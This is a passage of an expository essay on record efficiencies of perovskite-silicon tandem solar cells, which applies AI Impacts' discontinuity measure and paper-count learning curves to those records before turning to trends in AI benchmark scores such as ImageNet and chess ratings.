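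The new tandem was less efficient than the best cells of either material alone. Its voltage of 1.65 volts was higher than perovskite or silicon could produce separately, so the weakness was its current. Even if the fill factor was only 70%, an efficiency of 13.7% implies a current of less than 12 milliamperes per square centimetre, little more than half that of LONGi's later cells.

In October 2015 Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin (HZB), a German research centre, and EPFL reached 18% efficiency by putting perovskite on a silicon heterojunction cell, according to HZB's *Monolithic Perovskite/Silicon Tandem Solar Cell Achieves Record Efficiency* (2015). Heterojunction cells have a high voltage, but their amorphous silicon films cannot survive the 500 °C heating that porous titanium dioxide needs. Werner, Weng and colleagues therefore developed a low-temperature process, described in *Efficient Monolithic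 Perovskite/Silicon Tandem Solar Cell with Cell Area > 1 cm²*. Their tandems reached 21.2% on 0.17 square centimetres and 19.2% on 1.22, both well above what the component cells achieved separately.

These were the main steps, with the lead over the best silicon cell of the time:

| Date | Tandem efficiency | Group | Lead over silicon in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | 13.7% | MIT and Stanford | −11.9 |
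| October 2015 | 18% | HZB and EPFL | −7.6 |
| June 2018 | 27.3% | Oxford PV | 0.6 |
| January 2020 | 29.15% | HZB | 2.5 |
| December 2020 | 29.52% | Oxford PV | 2.8 |
| Late 2021 | 29.8% | HZB | 3.1 |
| Summer 2022 | 31.25% | EPFL and CSEM | 4.6 |
| December 2022 | 32.5% | HZB | 5.7 |
| April 2023 | 33.2% | KAUST | 6.4 |
| May 2023 | 33.7% | KAUST | 6.9 |
| November 2023 | 33.9% | LONGi | 7.1 |
| June 2024 | 34.6% | LONGi | 7.3 |
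| April 2025 | 34.85% | LONGi | 7.0 |
| May 2026 | 35.2% | LONGi | 7.1 |
| July 2026 | 35.5% | LONGi | 7.4 |

The May 2026 date is when the 35.2% cell entered the Solar Cell Efficiency Tables.

HZB's 2020 cell used a self-assembled monolayer to collect holes from the perovskite. It produced 1.92 volts and kept 95% of its efficiency after 300 hours of operation, according to Physics World's *Tandem solar cells break new record*. The next gains came largely from better use of light. *Record-breaking tandem solar cell now with precise scientific explanations* describes the regular pattern of tiny structures that HZB added in 2021. EPFL and the Swiss research centre CSEM then covered silicon with a textured surface like that of industrial cells. The texture raises the current, but a liquid coating tends to collect in its valleys, so they combined vapour and solution methods to make the perovskite.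 EPFL's *New world records* reports an efficiency of 31.25%.

HZB's next record, 32.5%, depended on a change at the perovskite's surface that reduced recombination. Steve Albrecht of HZB called it "a really big leap forward" that the team had not foreseen a few months earlier, according to PV Tech's *HZB reaches 32.5% perovskite/silicon tandem cell efficiency, reclaiming world record*. Within months, King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia announced 33.2%, and then 33.7%.

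LONGi also worked on the surface where electrons leave the perovskite for the C₆₀ layer. pv magazine's *Longi achieves 34.85% efficiency for two-terminal tandem perovskite solar cell* explains the design the company introduced in November 2023. A film of lithium fluoride reduces recombination but obstructs the current if it is too thick, so LONGi kept it thin and added an organic salt, ethylenediammonium diiodide, to passivate the spots the fluoride left bare. It also gave the silicon a fine texture on the front, which a perovskite solution can coat, and a coarse one on the back to absorb more infrared light.

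That design produced 1.97 volts with a fill factor of 83.0%. The 34.85% cell had a slightly higher voltage, about the same fill factor and a calculated current nearly 2% higher.

The European test centre ESTI certified the 35.5% cell, which LONGi presented on 14 July 2026, according to pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent*. A newer report, *Longi achieves 35.31% efficiency in perovskite-silicon tandem solar cell* (2026), describes a cell with an efficiency just below the July record and redesigned contact molecules that are less likely to stack on top of one another.

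Gains in the tandem efficiency record have slowed from about 4 percentage points a year between 2015 and 2018 to 1.2 a year between 2018 and late 2023, and 0.6 a year since then. The tandems' lead over silicon has stayed near 7 points since late 2023 because silicon cells improved almost as much.

### Passing the single-material records

| Level passed | Value at the time | Tandem | Margin in points | Margin in late 2026 |
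|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best silicon cell | 26.7% | Oxford PV, 27.3%, 2018 | 0.6 | 7.2 |
| Best single-junction cell of any material | 29.1% | Oxford PV, 29.52%, 2020 | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| Shockley–Queisser limit | 33.7% | LONGi, 33.9%, 2023 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

Oxford PV, a British company that grew out of Snaith's group, passed the first two levels with efficiencies of 27.3% and 29.52%. Fraunhofer ISE certified the first result, according to PV Tech's *Oxford PV takes record perovskite tandem solar cell to 27.3% conversion efficiency*. In PV Tech's *Oxford PV pushes tandem SHJ/perovskite cell conversion efficiency to record 29.52%*, the company's Chris Case gives the gallium arsenide record as 29.2% instead of 29.1%, which would reduce Oxford PV's margin over it to 0.3 points. HZB had reached 29.15% eleven months earlier, so whether HZB or Oxford PV was first to pass the gallium arsenide record depends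 on how that record is rounded.

pv magazine describes the 34.85% cell as the first certified double-junction tandem above the Shockley–Queisser limit. However, Green, Dunlop and colleagues, in *Solar cell efficiency tables (Version 63)*, had already listed LONGi's 33.9% cell, which NREL measured.

All three margins were small compared with the measurement uncertainty, which is 0.6 points for the gallium arsenide record alone. Later results clearly exceeded both levels. EPFL's 31.25% was two points above the gallium arsenide record, and LONGi's 34.6% was 0.9 points above the limit. Whether any of these crossings counts as a discontinuity depends on how fast the earlier records were rising.

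### Why silicon was the best partner

Cells combining perovskite and silicon passed 26.7%, the silicon record of 2018, that same year. Perovskite cells without silicon did not pass it until 2025. Perovskite could raise the efficiency of a combined cell before it could match silicon on its own, because it only had to make better use of the light that silicon used badly.

Tandems that pair perovskite with a less developed material than silicon have been less efficient. Green and colleagues list 30.1% for a very small cell made of two perovskites and 24.6% for perovskite on CIGS, although CIGS can have nearly the same band gap as silicon. Xinhua's *Solar cell developed by China sets world efficiency record* (2026) gives a certified 28.04% for perovskite on an organic cell. Decades of work on silicon, including surface passivation and heterojunctions, therefore contributed much to the tandem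 record.

Even with this help, the first tandem was far less efficient than silicon cells alone. Tandems took three years to overtake them, mostly because researchers had to learn how to make good perovskite layers without damaging the silicon cell underneath.

### Comparison with III-V tandems

III-V tandems still hold the overall record, at 39.5% in ordinary sunlight and 47.6% under concentration. The ordinary-sunlight record is four percentage points above LONGi's 35.5%. In 2015 the corresponding gap was 25 points.

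III-V cells lead because they use more absorbers. The 39.5% cell has three. Among cells with two absorbers in ordinary sunlight, perovskite on silicon is ahead, since the best III-V pair listed by Green and colleagues reached 32.9%. A three-absorber cell from Fraunhofer ISE and the Dutch institute AMOLF combines two III-V layers with silicon and reached 36.1% in 2023, so LONGi's tandem is not quite the most efficient cell that contains silicon.

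For most uses, cost matters more than these four points. III-V space cells cost around 1,000 times as much per watt as cells for use on Earth, according to Kerem Artuk of CSEM in EPFL's *Record efficiency for perovskite-silicon triple-junction solar cells*. Even if a perovskite-silicon cell cost twice as much per watt as plain silicon, a III-V cell would still cost around 500 times as much per watt as the perovskite-silicon cell. A 39.5% cell produces only 11% more power than a 35.5% cell of the same size, too little to justify that price on a roof. Satellite builders accept it because every extra kilogram or square metre is expensive to launch.

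Concentrating sunlight reduces the III-V material needed, because at 665 suns a cell can be several hundred times smaller than the lens above it. But the system needs precise lenses and sun-tracking motors, and it loses diffuse light. An improvement in the perovskite-silicon record is therefore more likely to affect ordinary solar power, even though it leaves the top line of the chart unchanged.

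### Two perovskites on silicon

A third absorber could narrow the efficiency gap with III-V cells. EPFL and CSEM put two perovskite layers on silicon and in 2026 reported a certified efficiency of 30.02%, up from the previous record of 27.1% for such cells. Their first, in 2018, reached 13%.

Three layers in series have to share the light. If they split the 42.6 milliamperes of a good silicon cell equally, each would carry about 14. The middle layer had been producing too little current, and the top layer too little voltage. The team raised the top layer's voltage to 1.4 volts by adding a molecule that guides crystal growth and reduces defects. A new three-step process improved the middle layer's absorption of near-infrared light, and nanoparticles beneath that layer reflect some light back through it.

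The result is still 5.5 percentage points below the best cell with a single perovskite layer. The third absorber raises the theoretical efficiency limit but adds another film and junction that must be made well. Christophe Ballif, who heads the EPFL laboratory, says triple-junction cells could reach "well above 40%". The team has also made a 54-square-centimetre version.

### Large cells and panels

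Large tandem cells have nearly caught up with small ones, judging by LONGi's results in successive editions of the efficiency tables (pv magazine reported those for 2024 and pv magazine those for 2026):

| Edition | About 1 cm² | Large cell | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 65, 2024 | 34.6% | 30.1% on 212 cm² | 4.5 |
| Version 66, 2025 | 34.85% | 33.0% on 261 cm² | 1.9 |
| Version 68, 2026 | 35.2% | 34.3% on 261 cm² | 0.9 |

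A LONGi cell of 274 square centimetres reached only 32.2% efficiency. The wafers in some of the company's silicon cells have the same full area, so the lower efficiency was probably measured over the whole cell, including edges that a mask would cover.

Cells made on production equipment are less efficient. In 2023, Oxford PV reported 28.6% for a cell of 258 square centimetres (PV Tech, *Oxford PV posts 28.6% efficiency on commercial perovskite-silicon tandem cell*). The Korean-owned manufacturer Qcells later matched this with a 331-square-centimetre cell from its German pilot line, according to PV Tech's *Qcells boasts 'world record' 28.6% efficiency M10 size perovskite-silicon cell*.

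| Module | Area | Efficiency | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford PV | 1.6 m² | 26.9% | June 2024 |
| Trinasolar | 0.12 m² | 30.6% | April 2025 |
| LONGi | 0.17 m² | 31.4% | 2026 |
| LONGi | 1.7 m² | 29.4% | 2026 |
| Trinasolar | about 3.1 m² | 29.2% | June 2026 |
| Silicon, for comparison (LONGi) | 1.9 m² | 26.4% | April 2026 |

The larger LONGi module is three percentage points more efficient than the best silicon module. PV Tech's *SERIS claims record 26.4% efficiency with perovskite-organic tandem solar cell* mentions that Trinasolar's big panel produces 907 watts. A silicon panel of the same size would produce about 780 watts at the 25.2% efficiency of LONGi's newest commercial series. The extra power is valuable where space is limited, and it spreads the cost of land, frames and installation over more watts.

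### Durability and sales

A tandem can only be as durable as its perovskite layer, because the layers are in series and a failing perovskite also limits the current from undamaged silicon. If the perovskite in the 34.85% cell lost a third of its current, the tandem's efficiency would fall to roughly 23% or 24%, below that of silicon alone.

Smaller losses would also eventually erase the advantage. If LONGi's 29.4% module lost 1% more of its output each year than the 26.4% silicon module, it would fall behind after about eleven years, less than half the usual guarantee period for silicon.

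Mixing bromine with iodine widens the perovskite's band gap, but under prolonged light the two halogens tend to separate into regions with different band gaps, which lowers the voltage. The perovskite-organic tandem that Xinhua describes contains an additive to slow this process. It kept 90% of its efficiency after 625 hours of light, which is only about as much full sun as a sunny place gets in four months. Perovskite-silicon cells need less bromine, because silicon works best with a narrower-gap partner than organic materials do, but the same process affects them.

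Oxford PV said in 2020 that its cells and modules had passed industry-standard reliability tests, though these mainly detect early failures. Moisture remains a concern. In June 2026 Oxford PV and Fraunhofer ISE presented a module that protects its tandem cells between two sheets of glass with sealed edges (Willis, 2026, *Oxford PV and Fraunhofer ISE combine technologies*). Its efficiency was 25.6%, barely higher than that of the best mass-produced silicon panels.

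Commercial sales have begun on a small scale. In September 2024, Oxford PV announced its first shipment of panels, which had an efficiency of 24.5% and were for a solar farm in the United States. Other companies are still building pilot lines. In November 2026, the French institute IPVF and the manufacturer Voltec Solar opened Europe's first pilot line for four-terminal tandem modules, according to PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*.

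## Did perovskites cause a jump? Records measured against time and research effort

The best perovskite-silicon cell is about seven percentage points ahead of the best silicon cell. Whether that lead counts as a jump depends on how fast the silicon record was rising before. Seven points are less than two years' progress in a field that gains four points a year, but seventy years' progress in one that gains a tenth of a point a year. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has developed a way to express such leads in years.

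### How AI Impacts measures a jump

The group wanted to know whether AI abilities are likely to leap ahead of their past trend, so its researchers looked for leaps in other technologies. They call a leap a discontinuity, and its size is the number of years by which a record arrived early:

Discontinuity in years = (new record − value expected from the trend) ÷ previous yearly gain

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example of measuring a jump in years of progress. A record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new invention reaches 800. The trend would have reached 610, so the invention is 190 units, or 95 years, ahead of it. Equivalently, the gain of 200 units is worth 100 years of progress, minus the five years that passed.

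Because of this subtraction, a record that pauses and then catches up does not count as a jump. The silicon record, for instance, stood at 25.0% from 1999 until Panasonic reached 25.6% in 2014. At the 1990s pace of about 0.2 points a year, that gain would have taken less than three years. It took fifteen, so Panasonic's cell was about twelve years behind the trend.

The group calls a discontinuity of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred years "large". The researchers also call a discontinuity "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new record really departed from it.

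The yearly gain is the average between the first and last points of a period the researchers pick by eye. They treat a curve that does not bend upward as a straight line, which suits solar efficiency. If two records in a row come unusually fast, they measure the third against the new, faster trend.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, covers 38 trends, from bridge spans to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty had at least one discontinuity of more than ten years, and fifteen had one of more than a hundred. Most of the discontinuities came from sparse or irregular data. Only ten events caused discontinuities that were both large and robust, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, and nuclear weapons, which were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive.

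The researchers chose these trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so the results give at most an upper bound for technology in general. Even so, 18 of the 38 trends had no substantial discontinuity, including the one for chess programs.

AI Impacts has not completed a case on solar efficiency, so the figures below are new calculations that apply the group's formula to record solar cell efficiencies.

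### The overall record

No perovskite cell has held the overall record, so perovskites cannot have caused a jump in it. They could still have changed how fast the record rose, so the table compares the average gains in percentage points per year before and after 2008. The values for March 2019, 46.0% with concentrated sunlight and 39.2% without, come from NREL (2019), a copy of the chart from that month.

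| Period | With concentration | Without concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 to 2008 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 2008 to March 2019 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| March 2019 to late 2026 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 2008 to late 2026 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

Since 2008, both records have risen at nearly their earlier pace on average, but unevenly. The record without concentration reached 38.8% in July 2013, the year perovskites entered the chart, and has gained only 0.7 points since. III-V cells account for all of these gains, and there is no sign that perovskites affected them.

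The dates of the records are uncertain by some months. *NREL updates interactive chart of solar cell efficiency* (pv magazine, 2022) gives 47.1% as the highest value on the chart in November 2022, although the 47.6% cell dates from May. Such delays hardly matter when the threshold is ten years.

The choice of trend matters much more, as the earlier takeover by III-V tandems shows. In 1989 Varian's tandem reached 27.6%. The size of its jump depends on which cell it overtook and on where the trend begins:

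| Previous record | Trend period | Points per year | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23%, 1985 | 1954 to 1985 | 0.55 | 4 |
| 23%, 1985 | 1977 to 1985 | 0.13 | 33 |
| 24.8%, 1989 | 1954 to 1989 | 0.54 | 5 |
| 24.8%, 1989 | 1977 to 1989 | 0.23 | 12 |

In the second row, the gain of 4.6 points would have taken 37 years at the slow pace of the early 1980s. It took four, which puts it 33 years ahead of the trend. But a gallium arsenide cell reached 24.8% at about the same time as Varian's tandem, so the last two rows are the fairer comparison. One is above the ten-year threshold and the other is below it. The trend was also too uneven for the jump to count as robust.

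Under concentrated light, Boeing's two-piece stack of 1989 was about 3.5 percentage points more efficient than the best gallium arsenide cell. That lead equals five years of progress at the average pace since 1954. For cells grown in one piece, the lead in 1994 was only about one point, or less than two years of progress.

No later III-V record in ordinary sunlight was a jump. The record rose from 33.8% in 2007 to 37.9% in February 2013. Even if a single cell had made that whole gain, it would have been only four or five years ahead of the trend since 1977.

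### The single-junction record

Perovskites do not hold the single-junction record either. It rose from 26.1% in 2008 to 29.1% in 2018 through the gallium arsenide cells of Alta Devices, an American company. If all three points had come at once in 2018, the jump would have been:

| Trend period | Points per year | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 to 2008 | 0.37 | −2 |
| 1977 to 2008 | 0.13 | 13 |
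| 1989 to 2008 | 0.07 | 34 |

The same gain is two years behind the trend or 34 years ahead of it, depending on how the trend is calculated. The actual steps were smaller, because Alta Devices set several records along the way. The highest figure is also sensitive to measurement error. At 0.07 points a year, ten years of progress add 0.7 points, barely more than the stated uncertainty of 0.6 points for the 29.1% cell.

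A perovskite cell may yet take the single-junction record, but it could hardly do so with a jump. The record rose by about 0.15 percentage points a year between 1989 and 2018. To be ten years ahead of that trend in 2027, a new cell would need an efficiency of nearly 32%, which is about the physical limit for an absorber with the band gap of formamidinium lead iodide. A perovskite cell that reached 29.2% in 2027 would set a record but still be several years behind the trend.

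### The record for cells built on silicon

Perovskites do hold the record if we count silicon cells with and without a perovskite layer on top as one group. Since 1989 this group's record has also been the record for all cells without III-V layers. The next table applies the formula to each of the first seven tandem records, using the average gain from 22.8% in 1989 to the record before it. The table includes a 28.0% cell that Oxford PV announced in December 2018.

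| New record | Gain in points | Points per year before | Years of progress | Years elapsed | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27.3%, June 2018 | 0.6 | 0.14 | 4.3 | 1 | 3 |
| 28.0%, December 2018 | 0.7 | 0.16 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 29.15%, January 2020 | 1.15 | 0.18 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 5 |
| 29.52%, December 2020 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 29.8%, late 2021 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 31.25%, summer 2022 | 1.45 | 0.22 | 6.7 | 0.6 | 6 |
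| 32.5%, December 2022 | 1.25 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 4 |

No single record was ten years ahead, and none since 2022 adds more than about two years. This result depends on complete data, however. Without the 28.0% cell, the January 2020 record would be a 1.85-point step, or 12 years of progress in 1.6 years, which would just pass the ten-year threshold.

Although no step was a jump, the steps followed each other so quickly that the line moved far above its old trend. The lead can be measured by extending the trend from 26.7% in 2017, silicon's last record before the tandems, to July 2026 and comparing it with LONGi's 35.5%:

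| Trend period | Points per year | Jump in June 2018, in years | Lead by July 2026, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 to 2017 | 0.33 | 1 | 18 |
| 1989 to 2017 | 0.14 | 3 | 54 |
| 1999 to 2017 | 0.09 | 5 | 84 |
| 2014 to 2017 | 0.37 | 1 | 15 |

Whichever period sets the trend, the first tandem record was less than ten years ahead of it, and the total lead is now more than ten years. The period from 1989 to 2017 is probably the best guide. Its trend gives 28.0% for July 2026, close to the 28.1% that the best silicon cell without perovskite had reached by then. Measured against that trend, perovskites have put the record about half a century ahead.

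The change in 2018 was therefore in the rate of improvement. The record for cells built on silicon has gained about one percentage point a year since 2017, seven times its earlier pace.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a similar case, the record for the highest temperature at which any material conducts electricity without resistance. That record rose by 0.41 degrees a year until researchers discovered a new class of ceramic superconductors in 1986, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace comments that the new technology brought a new rate of progress more than a jump. The superconductors did produce one large discontinuity, of 140 years, in 1987, but perovskite tandems have produced none of comparable size.

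If the line also includes cells with III-V layers on silicon, perovskites do not hold the record today, because the 36.1% cell on NLR's chart is still more efficient than LONGi's.

### The record for emerging materials

Compared only with the other emerging materials, perovskites came closest to a jump when they first appeared on the chart. Green and colleagues list a dye-sensitised cell by Sharp that reached 11.9% in September 2012. EPFL's 14.1% perovskite cell followed in 2013. Dye-sensitised cells had gained 0.23 points a year since 1991, so the extra 2.2 points equalled nearly ten years of progress at that rate, or about nine after subtracting the time between the two cells. The slower trend from 2008 to 2012 gives a result of ten years.

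The next record, KRICT's 16.2% in December 2013, was another six years ahead. By 2019 perovskites had reached 25.2%, about fifty years ahead of the old trend, which would have given 13.5%. Most of this lead again came from a series of moderate steps.

### Why the newcomers did not leap ahead

A technology that improves quickly from a low level usually passes the old record by a small margin, because someone measures it shortly before and shortly after it does so. It can pass the record by a large margin only if something keeps it out of the competition until it is already much better.

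Grace describes how this happened with aircraft. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But planes could not fly that far until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as ships. The transatlantic speed record therefore jumped in a single day, although planes had been improving gradually for sixteen years.

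Perovskite-silicon tandems had no such barrier. A test laboratory could certify them as soon as they worked for long enough to measure, and the first one was much less efficient than silicon cells. Single-junction perovskite cells faced a small barrier, because the early ones didn't last long enough for any laboratory to certify. This is partly why their first point on the chart came close to a jump.

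A different kind of record could still produce a large jump. Suppose a record chart included only cells proven to last 25 years, and today's best silicon cell qualified. When a 35.5% tandem also qualified, the record would rise by 7.2 percentage points, even though the tandem's efficiency had not changed. That rise would equal about 18 years of progress at silicon's pace since 2022, or nearly 50 years at its average pace since 1989.

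### Extending the perovskite trend instead

Extrapolating the old record would have missed the rise of perovskites, but extrapolating perovskites would have led to a worse error. Their record rose from 3.8% in 2009 to 20.1% in 2015, or 2.7 points a year. A forecaster who extended that line would have expected perovskites to pass gallium arsenide in 2018 and the Shockley–Queisser limit in 2020. These are the forecasts for 2025:

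| Method | Forecast for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 47% |
| Constant percentage growth | 323% |
| Constant share of the remaining distance to a 32% limit | 29% |
| Actual record, May 2025 | 27.3% |

Extrapolating the records in a straight line predicts a single-junction cell about as efficient as the best four-junction cell is under sunlight concentrated 665 times. Extrapolating constant growth of 32% a year predicts an efficiency of about 300%, which is physically impossible.

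The third method assumes that researchers close about 13% of the remaining gap to the limit each year. A forecaster could have used it in 2015, because physicists had known the limit since 1961. Its forecast is within two points of the real value but still too high. It has perovskites matching the gallium arsenide record by 2025, when they were nearly two points below it.

### Efficiency plotted against research papers

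All these calculations measure progress in calendar time. Phillip Dale of the University of Luxembourg and Michael Scarpulla of the University of Utah think time is the wrong scale for comparing materials, because far more people have worked on some than on others. In *Efficiency versus effort* (2022), they therefore plotted record efficiencies against the total number of research papers on each material. The study appeared in *Solar Energy Materials and Solar Cells* in 2023.

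They measured research effort by counting papers. They would have preferred to use money or working hours, but nobody has such data for the whole world. They searched databases for the name of each material together with "photovoltaic" or "solar cell". For each record, they added up all papers since the first working cell of that material.

On the chart of efficiency against time, perovskites rise far more steeply than cadmium telluride or CIGS. Against papers, the three follow almost the same curve. Each reached 10% efficiency within 100 papers and 20% to 24% within 10,000. On average, efficiency rose by five points for every tenfold increase in papers:

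Gain in efficiency ≈ 5 points × log₁₀(total papers now ÷ total papers before)

The research effort needed for each gain therefore rises steeply. The pair's rule of thumb is that going from 5% to 10% efficiency takes about a hundred papers and going from 10% to 15% takes a thousand (pv magazine, 2023).

By the time of the study, researchers had published about 27,000 papers on perovskite cells, compared with 8,800 on CIGS and 6,000 on cadmium telluride. According to the formula, having three times as many papers as CIGS should give perovskites an advantage of 2.4 percentage points. UNIST's 25.5% perovskite cell of 2020 beat the best CIGS cell of the time by 2.2 points.

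The formula also shows how a growing field can make steady progress over time. Efficiency rises by 1.5 points a year if the total number of papers doubles every year, but by only 0.2 points if the total grows by 10% a year. Perovskites gained 16.3 points between 2009 and 2015, which by the formula requires the total to grow about 1,800-fold. That is plausible for a field that started with one paper in 2009 and produced some 1,300 in 2015 alone.

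Dale and Scarpulla conclude that perovskite efficiency rose so quickly mainly because so many researchers worked on it, and that each percentage point took about as much research effort as it did for the older thin films.

### Materials that do not follow the curve

Silicon lies close to the shared curve. Gallium arsenide rises at the same rate but from a higher level. Dale and Scarpulla attribute the higher level to the industry that makes lasers and light-emitting diodes from III-V materials, which developed methods for growing very pure crystals. Papers on solar cells do not include that industry's work.

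Other materials are below the curve. Kesterite, a compound of copper, zinc and tin with sulphur or selenium, made a promising start and then stagnated, although its researchers could borrow much from work on CIGS. Dye-sensitised, organic and quantum-dot cells took thousands of papers to make small gains. Effort alone cannot explain the success of perovskites, because similar groups put great effort into dye-sensitised cells, whose record is still only 13%.

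A technology that sits low on the plot can later rise. About ten years before the study, Dale and Scarpulla's early plots showed dye-sensitised cells doing better than organic ones. Chemists then found better electron-accepting molecules for organic cells, whose record rose from 5–6% in 2008 to 19.2% in mid-2023, according to pv magazine. Quantum dots also improved, partly because researchers began making them from perovskites.

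The two researchers suggest that the curve's shape may come from physics, because a cell's voltage rises with the logarithm of its external radiative efficiency. They call this speculation, and it can explain only part of the shape. A tenfold increase in radiative efficiency adds about 0.06 volts, which raises the efficiency of a 20% cell by roughly one percentage point. A gain of five points for each tenfold increase in papers would need several tenfold increases in radiative efficiency, or gains in current and fill factor as well. In perovskite cells, the current more than doubled between 2009 and 2014.

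### How far the effort explanation holds

Research effort may be a result of record efficiencies as well as a cause, because a record attracts researchers, who then write papers. Many groups moved to perovskites only after the solid cells of 2012, and most of the 27,000 papers came later still. Dale and Scarpulla (2023), in *The PV Efficiency vs R&D Effort Learning Curve for Research-Stage Material Technologies*, acknowledge that the curves are correlations. The data cannot show whether progress came from the whole field or from a few leading groups.

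The match between materials is also less striking than it looks. Record efficiencies and running totals of papers can never fall, so any two such series will rise together. On a logarithmic scale, miscounting the papers by a factor of two moves a point by the equivalent of only 1.5 percentage points of efficiency. Bad data therefore has little effect on the comparison, but moderate differences between materials are also hard to detect.

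Several kinds of effort are missing from the counts, and they bias the comparison in different directions:

- Companies often publish little. Manufacturers such as First Solar and LONGi set many of the recent cadmium telluride and silicon records, so those materials took more work than their papers suggest. Counting it would make perovskites look easier to improve.
- Perovskite researchers inherited contacts and methods from dye-sensitised and organic cells. Papers on those cells count towards the older materials, although they also helped perovskites. Counting them would make perovskites look harder to improve.
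- Many papers on perovskite cells deal with durability, large panels or tandems, and do little for the single-junction record. Leaving them out would again make perovskites look easier.

Nobody has measured these effects, so the data cannot show that perovskites needed exactly as much work as CIGS. But the data do make it unlikely that a better absorber explains the whole difference in speed. Researchers published an average of around 2,000 papers a year on perovskites, compared with about 100 a year on cadmium telluride since its first thin-film cell in 1962.

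Perovskites attracted many researchers partly because the films are cheap and simple to make. Dale and Scarpulla trace that low cost and simplicity to the material's relatively weak bonds. If they are right, the weak bonds that let perovskite cells degrade easily also helped them improve quickly.

The study covers only single-junction cells. Its follow-up paper proposes the same analysis for tandems, which would be more relevant to the one record that perovskites did change. Researchers doing that analysis would have to decide how many silicon papers to count, since a perovskite-silicon cell depends on research on both materials.

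### How common jumps are in general

Because AI Impacts looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, its results do not show how often an ordinary technology has one. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to find out using a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, which had not been compiled to find jumps. He took 50 technologies from the list, read about each and recorded his judgement in a table.

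Sempere's *Added techprior database* (2020) covers 50 technologies, of which 19 have a plausible discontinuity, 13 may have one and 18 probably have none. Sempere considered 12 of the discontinuities big, a rate of 24%. He assumed that about a third of these would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust discontinuities, which leaves 4 of the 50, or 8%. AI Impacts itself found such discontinuities in 12 of its 38 trends, or 32%.

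The list avoids one selection problem but has others. Its entries differ greatly in breadth. Aviation and robotics each cover many technologies, any of which might have had a jump, while the portable gas stove is a single product. The list also includes perpetual motion machines, which count as a technology without a discontinuity. Wikipedia's editors are more likely to write histories of inventions that became important.

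The judgements are subjective too. Sempere did not calculate how many years ahead of a trend each advance was, and he noted that he knew little about some fields, such as chromatography. His interest in discontinuities may also have led him to see too many. The 8% also depends on a guess that one in three would be confirmed by closer examination.

His standard also differs from AI Impacts'. He classified radar as a big discontinuity because several countries developed it extremely fast during the Second World War, although it improved through a series of versions. Perovskites might well qualify on the same grounds. By AI Impacts' formula, they changed the slope of some records, but no single step equalled ten years of progress.

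The lack of a large jump is unsurprising. AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large, robust discontinuities per trend per year, even among trends chosen because they looked likely to contain one. At that rate, any given solar record would have had less than a 2% chance of one in the 17 years since the first perovskite cell.

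## How changes of method appear on charts of AI performance

Records of the best AI scores also span several changes of method. In the four cases below, no new method put the best score ten years ahead of its earlier trend, which is the threshold AI Impacts uses for a substantial discontinuity. But after the most recent change, the best scores began to rise about twice as fast.

### Neural networks in image recognition

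In the annual ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, researchers wrote programs to label photographs. A program could suggest five labels for each image, and it made an error if none of them was right. The best error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network that learned from the training images which patterns to look for, had an error rate of 16.4%. No other team got below 25%.

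AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet was three years ahead of the trend. The best error rate had fallen by 2.4 percentage points in the previous year, so AlexNet's gain of 9.4 points equalled 3.9 years of progress in one year. A linear trend is a doubtful model here, because cutting an error rate from 2% to 1% is harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%. AI Impacts therefore repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the error rate and with its reciprocal, and got four and six years respectively. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* uses a lower error rate for AlexNet, 15.3%, which would raise the highest estimate to seven years.

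All of these estimates depend on a trend drawn through two points. If the best program of 2011 had mislabelled 27% of the images instead of 25.8%, the three estimates would be about 8, 10 and 14 years. The later trend is clearer. Neural networks won the following contests, and by 2015 the best error rate was 3.6%. The error rate fell by about 40% a year after 2012, compared with 9% between 2010 and 2011.

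### Chess programs

Chess has a much longer record. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) plays programs against each other on standard hardware and rates them on the Elo scale, where a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score about 64%. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump in the best rating between 1984 and 2018 that equaled more than ten years of progress at the previous rate.

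The largest jump in chess program ratings came in 2008 and equaled four years of progress. The program Deep Rybka 3 took first place on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list just as the association moved some programs to a faster computer, and the average program on the list gained 120 points. Other rating lists, which kept their old hardware, recorded a smaller but still large jump, so better software and better hardware both contributed.

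The series ends too early to show the effect of self-taught neural networks. In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, but never released it, so the SSDF could not test it. Leela Chess Zero, a public program based on the same idea, appeared in 2018, the last year of the series. AI Impacts does not record whether Leela was on the list. The smooth trend is therefore evidence about conventional programs, which search through many moves and judge positions by rules that people wrote.

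### From recurrent networks to transformers

Until 2017 most language models were recurrent networks, usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, which compares all the words in a passage directly with one another. Nearly all leading language models have used it since.

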